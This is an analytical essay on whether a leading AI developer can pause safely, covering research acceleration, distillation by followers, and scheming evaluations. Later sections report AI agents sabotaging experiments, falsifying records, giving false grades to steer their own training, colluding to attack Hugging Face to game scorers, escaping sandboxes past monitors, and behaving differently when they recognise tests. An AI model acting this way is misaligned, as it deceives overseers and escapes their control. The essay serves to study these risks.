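The same lag in months may now represent more progress than it used to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to assess whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, which is that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).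 At the earlier pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, the drop to 1.4 may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

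METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up over the next year. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, which the company said could accelerate other developers.

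The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because computers can check answers automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are not getting any simpler to measure.

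How a faster leader affects the lag depends on the follower. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's pace doubles. The table shows where both are a year later, with the capability gap in months of progress at the old pace.

| What the follower does | Capability gap | Backward lag | Forward lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace at the same time | 3 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
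| Doubles its pace three months later | 6 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Keeps its old pace | 15 | 7.5 months | 15 months |

A constant lag of three months therefore means the capability gap has doubled, because each month now contains twice as much progress. If the follower doesn't speed up, the leader's available time is twice the backward lag. Real followers have probably sped up somewhat. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out closer to the leader than Kimi K3 had, which would be hard to explain if Moonshot had kept its old pace while the leaders accelerated.

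A wider capability gap could make containment easier, since a trustworthy AI at the leading company would outmatch a follower's scheming AI by more. But the leader would still have only three months for work that moves at human speed, such as installing software fixes or checking what an AI researcher has done. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if safety knowledge advances at half the leader's full speed, a three-month pause lets it catch up with 1.5 months of excess capability. A leader racing at its old full speed would build up that much excess in three months, or in one month if its pace doubled and safety research did not speed up.

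## How followers catch up, and whether they slow when the leader slows

A leader that stops for three months loses a three-month lead only if its followers keep their old pace. How much they slow down, if at all, depends on how much of their progress requires the leader's models and discoveries.

### Competing with less computing power

Most followers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) combined. These followers can try to find better algorithms than the leaders have, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders. Copying and distillation mainly help them catch up, although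 a follower that has caught up needs a smaller breakthrough to get ahead.

To narrow the gap, a method also has to help the follower more than it helps the leader. If both adopt it, a tenfold difference in computing power stays tenfold.

Followers do invent things. DeepSeek devised a way to reduce the memory a model needs and a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, that needs less computation. Scarce computing power encourages this sort of work, and a small developer loses less when a risky training run fails. But AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments, so the leaders, which have more of it, can test more ideas. They also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI developed transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and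 Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely than followers to be the faster innovators.

Followers can copy quickly because researchers talk and change jobs, and sometimes a rival only needs to learn that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth as much computing power as o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

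Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying leaves them plenty to work out themselves. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish their models.

Of the ways followers catch up, distillation has the best evidence. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were trained on R1's outputs, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so distillation works less well on very small models. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general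 use, and a model that reasons well in many settings usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

### What followers took from Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

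Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. This suggests that a follower can depend closely on the leader's pace.

*3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (Babu) reports that the three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and TechInformed found no public reply from any of them. Many observers had little sympathy for Anthropic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the company had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

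The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table covers different periods for different companies, so it is not a fair ranking of them.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
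| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software and study new model designs.

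These figures measure how hard the companies tried, but not how much they gained. A 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, calls distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. However, the advisory is imprecise about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August. It may be referring to later versions of R1 and V3.

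Nathan Lambert, who follows open-weight models closely, thinks distillation matters less. He writes in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that it helps Chinese developers with benchmark scores but is "not a panacea". He says restricting it would not decide the balance between open and closed models, and he expects money to matter more.

The argument has been fiercest over Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot in September. A Moonshot employee replied to Kratsios that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must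 have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusation "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

The joke works well against the claim that K3 is merely a copy of Fable, but less well against the narrower charge that Moonshot used some Fable data. Anthropic had first released Fable in June, before temporarily shutting off access, and a developer can add distilled data late in training. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (mostly words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion from Claude.

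China's foreign ministry attributes the country's progress to "self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its competitors and Beijing would like its engineers to get the credit. There is fairly strong evidence of large-scale distillation, but nobody has measured how much of the followers' progress it accounts for.

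### How long a lead lasts

An illustrative calculation shows why that share matters. Suppose the leader and the follower each normally make one month of progress per month. The leader then cuts its speed by a fraction *t*. A share *c* of the follower's progress depends on the leader and shrinks by the same fraction. The leader now moves at 1 − *t* and the follower at 1 − *ct*, so the follower gains *t*(1 − *c*) months on the leader each month. A lead of *L* months lasts

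*L* / (*t*(1 − *c*)) months

With a three-month lead, the results are as follows.

| Cut in the leader's speed | Follower independent (*c* = 0) | Follower half dependent (*c* = 0.5) | Follower three-quarters dependent (*c* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 100% (full pause) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Whatever the size of the cut, the leader can fit in three, six or twelve months' worth of full-time safety work, depending on *c*.

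The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with American companies if they stopped. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, which implies that *c* is two thirds if the lead is four months and one third if it is eight. If the group is right, American companies could pause for considerably longer than the measured lag suggests before China caught up.

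But the formula assumes that the follower slows as soon as the leader does, which is doubtful. A follower three months behind still has more to learn from the leader's existing models, which stay on sale while the leader pauses its training. The follower could keep distilling them, and would run short of things to learn only as it got close to the leader. So *c* might be nearly zero for much of the pause.

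Followers also depend on the leaders as a group. If Anthropic alone slowed down, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI and Google instead, so the slowdown would hardly affect them.

Once the follower catches up, its pace depends on how well it can innovate. If *c* is 0.5 and the leader is still paused, the follower moves into the lead at half its old pace. A company that only distilled other developers' models could never get ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said this of the Chinese because they distill American models, but DeepSeek's inventions show that Chinese developers do more than distill. On the threshold view, a follower can be dangerous without overtaking anyone.

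### Withholding a model from followers

A leader that wants followers to slow down therefore has to limit what they can learn from its existing models, most directly by withholding its best one. Anthropic does not offer Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 to the general public, and it has seen no attempts to distill either model.

A company that withholds its best model may gain little if a close competitor sells one nearly as good. For example, before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distill hacking skills from Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to another American company's leading model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Its employees chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry reports. Zhipu apparently got that far without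 any of Mythos's outputs.

Withholding a model also reduces outside scrutiny. When a model is on sale, thousands of users and independent researchers can notice strange behaviour that its developer missed or would rather not discuss. The developer of a private model decides which evaluators to invite and what they may publish. For example, most of the best evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic was redacted. Governments may give companies another reason for secrecy. After the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggests that American companies may now be wary of showing their strongest models.

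Milder defences against distillation can also hinder outside safety research. Claude now summarises its reasoning because the full version is valuable training material for a competitor, but outside researchers would look for signs of scheming in that full version. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. A researcher who sends a model thousands of similar test questions may look much like a distiller, and could unknowingly study altered answers.

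### Chips and stolen weights

Followers also need chips to train models and to distill other companies' models on a large scale. American export controls bar China from buying the most advanced chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes China's computing power deficit as large and growing. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Zhipu publicly asked in February for help with a shortage of computing resources.

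Some companies get around the export controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites American prosecutors' charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from another country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

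A chip shortage slows the part of a follower's progress that does not depend on the leader. Suppose a shortage cuts that part to three quarters of its normal pace for the follower in the earlier example, with *c* at 0.5. A leader three months ahead could then pause fully for eight months, instead of six, before the follower caught up.

Theft of the leader's weights would make these calculations irrelevant. The campaigns that Anthropic describes took Claude's outputs, and a model trained on outputs gains the original's abilities gradually and imperfectly. A thief who took the weights would have the whole model at once, even if the developer had never released it, and the lead in capability would disappear. A pause makes theft worse in one respect, because the stolen model would match the leader's best until the leader trained a better one. Export controls would still limit how many copies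 the thief could run.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic argues in *2028* that Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data to compete but lack computing power, and have stayed close only through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. If the United States and its allies blocked these routes, they might gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

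Part of Anthropic's argument is that close competition pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also thinks a large lead would improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

In the formula, a 12-month lead allows a full year's pause even if the follower does not slow. That is closer to the time Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs. But the paper's proposals, which are to restrict chips, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad, would not oblige an American company to use any of its longer lead for safety.

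Critics worry that export controls will push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began, and that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The production figures are the stronger argument. The controls could still have added to Beijing's earlier push, since Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy Huawei's. Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese AI to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years, but is much less sure about later years.

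Blocking distillation could have a similar drawback. Suppose the half-dependent follower is again three months behind, and the United States cuts off everything it gets from the leader. The follower now moves at half speed, so after a year it is nine months behind. If the leader then pauses, the follower needs 18 months to catch up at that speed, but only nine if it has spent the year learning to do without American models and is back at full speed. Nine months is still better for the leader than the six the follower would have needed without the cut-off. The advantage shrinks if the follower adapts faster, and disappears if it replaces the American help within about six months.

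Axios argues that every move to protect the American lead gives rivals another reason to find a way around it. Its example is Sakana AI, a Japanese company that sells a system that switches between publicly available models and advertises it as free from the risk of export controls.

The measures may also make cooperation harder. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that, after the agencies' advisory, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry still called for more cooperation the same day, and the two presidents still planned to meet that month. But a Chinese developer that sees American safety policy as a way to keep China behind has less reason to trust a leader that has paused, and so less reason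 to stop once it has caught up.

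## Scheming tests on leading and trailing models

Nobody can yet test whether a model built by a rival that caught up with a paused leader would scheme, but since 2025 researchers have run some of the same tests on leading and trailing models. Most of these tests count how often a model deceives its user, secretly undermines a task it objects to, or breaks rules to finish a task. Such behaviour falls short of scheming in the strict sense, which requires a hidden aim and a plan for pursuing it.

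The resulting rates measure a model's tendency to misbehave, but not its ability to get away with it. Suppose a weak model tries to deceive people in 30% of tests and they catch 95% of its attempts. It succeeds in 1.5% of tests. A stronger model that tries in only 5% of tests but escapes notice half the time succeeds in 2.5%. The stronger model is more dangerous even though it tries one-sixth as often, and it could probably do more harm each time it succeeded.

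### Followers in the same tests as leaders

Some of the broadest comparisons come from Petri, a tool that Anthropic built for testing models in simulated situations. Its first audit, in October 2025, covered 14 models and 111 scenarios, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst score for deceiving users, about 0.07. Moonshot's Kimi K2 did slightly better, followed by xAI's Grok-4. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.01.

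Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 scenarios twice on each model. The newest frontier models generally behaved better than their predecessors, although they were also more capable. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them. Anthropic has an interest in these results, and its Claude Opus 4.5 tied for first place with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. However, models from Google and OpenAI also scored every transcript, which makes simple favouritism less likely.

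*The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 models in 1,396 scenarios and found that several weaker models misbehaved more often than leading ones. In scenarios involving deception, DeepSeek V3 misbehaved 46% of the time, GPT-5 34% and Claude 4.5 17%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that is far too weak to threaten anyone, had one of the highest rates, at 44%. The leading models also differed a great deal from each other. In scenarios about avoiding oversight, GPT-5 misbehaved 20% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek R1 (21%) and twice as often as Claude 4.5 (10%).

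The most useful comparison for recent models is from Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, who used four fictional situations:

- An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment and has a chance to sabotage it secretly.
- A company founder asks an agent to help him hide a payment he made to himself.
- A model has to judge whether another model obeyed its instructions. An honest answer would help train future models to stop refusing requests that it may consider unethical.
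- An agent discovers that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and could leak the evidence.

The table gives the results for one recent model from each of five developers. Each model went through the sabotage, fraud and leaking scenarios 20 times and made 90 judgements.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Tampering with records for the founder | False judgements | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
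| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% | 1 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% | 1 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% | 0 of 20 |

The two Chinese models did worst at refusing to help the founder, but that is a failure to prevent misuse rather than a sign of scheming. Models from Google and Anthropic had the highest rates of secret sabotage and false judgements, which are closer to scheming.

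The false judgements most resemble scheming, because the model gives a wrong answer to influence how developers train later models. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequences, so that the false answer would train away the refusals, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The correct answer had not changed, so the expected effect on training must have caused most of the errors. Defining obedience more strictly in the instructions also helped, and Claude models then gave false judgements in at most 23% of cases.

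Gemini showed a strong tendency to sabotage but a limited ability to hide it. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything was normal. When the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved data, Gemini admitted what it had done. It had also written out its plan in reasoning that people could read.

These figures can't rank the developers. Lynch and colleagues looked for situations in which models would misbehave, and developed the sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the judgements, they chose cases involving AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models tend to treat as moral issues. A similar search using Kimi might have found situations in which Kimi does much worse. With only 20 runs, a model that never sabotaged anything could still have a true sabotage rate of up to 16%, at the 95% confidence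 level.

### Does misbehaviour rise with capability?

In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to cheat in hacking exercises, for instance by attacking a computer outside the exercise. Across developers, more capable models did not seem to cheat more often. AISI thinks a model's training, including its safety training, has a large effect on how much it cheats.

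Scheming rates can rise quickly within one company. AISI built a simulated test in which a model faces a difficult hacking exercise and might resort to planting malicious code in software belonging to uninvolved people. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 6% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra tried in 29%.

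In November, AISI published results for eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise at OpenAI, from 0% to 7% and then 32%. At Anthropic, the rate rose from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less for three later models.

Greater ability may explain part of the rise. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5 may therefore have scored zero because it lacked the skill to attack, not because it was unwilling. The same could be true of a trailing developer's model that passes the test today, and a more skilled successor with the same tendencies might fail.

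The later fall at Anthropic may have occurred because the company trained its models better or because the models detected that AISI was testing them. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, and the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement is real.

These models were also probably not scheming in the strict sense. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task and convinced itself that the people it attacked were part of the exercise. Unclear instructions contributed too. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra misbehaved most, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of bounds, it attacked in 4 of 49. Those four attacks are more worrying because the model broke a clear rule.

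Neither study included an open-weight model, so AISI's test cannot show whether Chinese models follow the same path.

### The ability to hide is growing at the frontier

The evidence on ability points more clearly towards the leaders. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening in frontier models, some faster than AISI had expected. One is the models' need to reason in writing. According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to.

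AISI's researchers also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what an AI can reach. A monitor had access only to the models' actions, and recent models got past it more often than earlier models had. The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

Since the researchers asked for this behaviour, the results measure ability and are only weak evidence of how often a model would try to hide something unprompted. Ability still matters, because companies increasingly depend on monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended, so they need to be able to stop an agent before it causes harm. A leader whose next model can evade the monitors has a good reason to pause, even if that model is no more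 inclined to misbehave than the current one.

Questioning a model about its behavior cannot replace monitoring it. In AISI's study of cheating, models that had tried to cheat described their actions as wrong less than half the time when questioned. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a developer that relied on their answers would have missed much of the cheating.

### The attack on Hugging Face

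The most serious known case of AI agents working together against their instructions happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company gave a hacking test to tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had accidentally set many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. They realised that the attack was unethical and outside the task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.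 Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained actions that an agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not people, and the investigators found no sign of a long-term plan to gain power. The attack still involved covert cooperation on a scale that a single weaker agent could not have managed.

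Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but others used an unusually persistent model that OpenAI had not released, so outsiders comparing public models could not have tested it.

Later the same month, AISI had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the owner to accept it.

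Both incidents involved models from leading companies, which fits the idea that danger appears first at the frontier. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists a similar incident at Meta, which trails the three leaders. Leading companies also run more agents on difficult tasks, so they have more chances to see rare failures.

The leading developers also let in more outside investigators. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their best internal models and a lot of private information, but no Chinese developer took part. A similar incident at Moonshot or DeepSeek might never become public, or the company might not notice it.

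### Is the risk concentrated at the frontier?

The ability to scheme seems to be concentrated in the leading developers' models, but the tendency to scheme does not. The leaders' models are the best at avoiding monitors, and their agents caused the most serious known incidents. Some weaker models misbehave just as often but mainly lack the skill to do much damage. If a follower's model gained that skill without better safety training, it would probably become more dangerous. The tests therefore support the leader's reason for caution at the frontier, but they do not suggest that followers' models will be safe when they become as capable.

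None of these tests can be used to estimate *q*, the chance in the earlier calculation that the follower's AI schemes, because they measure milder behaviour in weaker models. They also give no reason to assume that a follower's AI would be less likely to scheme than the AI of a leader that took no special care.

Models' ability to recognise tests makes this conclusion less certain. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it suspected a test. Its rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. If leading models are better at recognising tests, their low rates may partly reflect that skill, and their advantage over trailing models may be smaller than it looks.

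Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it saw were fabricated. It may have been more willing to attack because it thought nobody would be hurt. This could have exaggerated the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, although Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour concerning.

Good results may not hold for a developer's later models, either. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, never attempted the full attack in AISI's test. By September, OpenAI had a model that attempted it in almost a third of runs. A leading developer that concluded from an April test that it needed no pause would have relied on evidence that was out of date within five months. A Chinese developer whose model passed could make the same mistake.

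### Comparing models of equal capability

Most comparisons so far use models available at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of capability and developers' training. Kimi K2.6 scores close to the older GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Testing all three in the same scenarios would better show whether Moonshot's training produces more or less misbehaviour than OpenAI's or Google's at a given level of capability.

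*PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power, shows that researchers can assemble a group of American and Chinese models with similar average capability. Among its 24 models, the American ones averaged 58.2 on a set of science and general knowledge questions, and the Chinese ones averaged 60.4. The researchers measured both capability and bias with the models' reasoning switched off.

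For a scheming test, researchers would have to match models by their performance on long tasks and their ability to avoid a monitor, with reasoning switched on, not by exam score. Two models with the same exam score may differ greatly in how well they carry out a long plan, and open-weight models seem to trail further on long tasks. Researchers would also need to record how often each model identified the scenario as a possible test, since equally capable models might differ in this too.

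The scenarios should not favour any one developer's models. Lynch and colleagues recommend a fixed set that all researchers can share. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate of misbehaviour from a 15% rate, researchers would need roughly 140 runs per model, seven times as many as Lynch and colleagues used in their sabotage scenario.

Open-weight models are also harder to compare, because people can run the same weights in different ways. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot's model both through the company's own service, with reasoning and a safety filter, and through another host with neither. A fair comparison would need to cover the main ways people use the model and, preferably, versions that others have retrained.

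One matched pair would still show only how two models behave at one level of capability. To find out whether followers become dangerous at the same level as leaders, researchers would have to repeat the comparison as both improved. If Chinese models also went from no attacks to attacking in a third of runs when they reached GPT-6 Astra's level, this would be good evidence that current training methods produce the behaviour at that level. If their rates stayed low, and the models were not recognising the test, the leader would have less reason to fear that a follower would repeat its failures.

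## Safety practice at Chinese and open-weight developers

A leading developer's restraint does more than delay the danger if followers test their models for dangerous abilities, train them against deception and hold back those that fail. The claim that restraint only delays the danger assumes that followers take no care. Audits and published policies give some evidence of how much care followers take, but they mostly show what companies disclose.

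### What developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts assessed public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and survey answers from the five companies that replied. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0. The table includes the three areas most closely related to scheming.

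| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

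A safety framework is a company's plan for which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if it finds them. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published one by June. Meta had. Reviewers praised its analysis of how harm might occur, but Meta kept its thresholds secret and gave its board no power over releases. The index does not cover Moonshot, which develops Kimi K3.1 Pro, or Amazon, which develops Ergo.

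Some Western developers also scored low. Elon Musk's xAI scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral came last. The leaders did not do well on existential safety either, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of these companies now say that whether they pause depends on what competitors do.

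An F from the Future of Life Institute may mean that a company does no safety work or that it publishes none, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell which. Z.ai answered the survey and was more open than its Chinese peers. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, reported that Z.ai had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. Six months later, reviewers still criticised the company for leaving the matter to the government.

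Chinese companies seldom publish safety test results either. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises research by the firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. SemiAnalysis could match safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have tested other models privately. The total probably also includes many minor models, so the share with published results could be higher for the flagship models that matter most here.

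Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracks models from several countries with a risk index covering hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that the highest loss-of-control score had risen 50% in a year, a larger rise than in any other area. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. The hacking scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This suggests that progress on misuse should not be counted as progress on scheming.

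### DeepSeek's new policy

On 3 December 2026, six months after the institute's evidence cutoff, DeepSeek published a risk policy. It covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes humans becoming unable to correct a model or shut it down. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that the company distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive and one that also tends to do so.

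DeepSeek compares each new model with its rivals separately in each area of risk:

- A model at level L1 is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish its weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- A model at L2 matches or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the closed frontier. It needs further analysis, protective measures and the approval of an ethics committee.
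- A model at L3 has reached the frontier. DeepSeek will publish its weights only if the remaining risk is below its limit by a safety margin, which it records internally.

If the leading developer paused, DeepSeek's models would reach L3 as they caught up, so the policy's strictest rule would apply just as the lead ran out. But 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the responses to an unacceptable risk as delaying release, switching to another version or removing the dangerous ability. None of these would slow the training of the next model. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product. It may invite outside experts, but because its members are internal, outsiders have little way to check its decisions.

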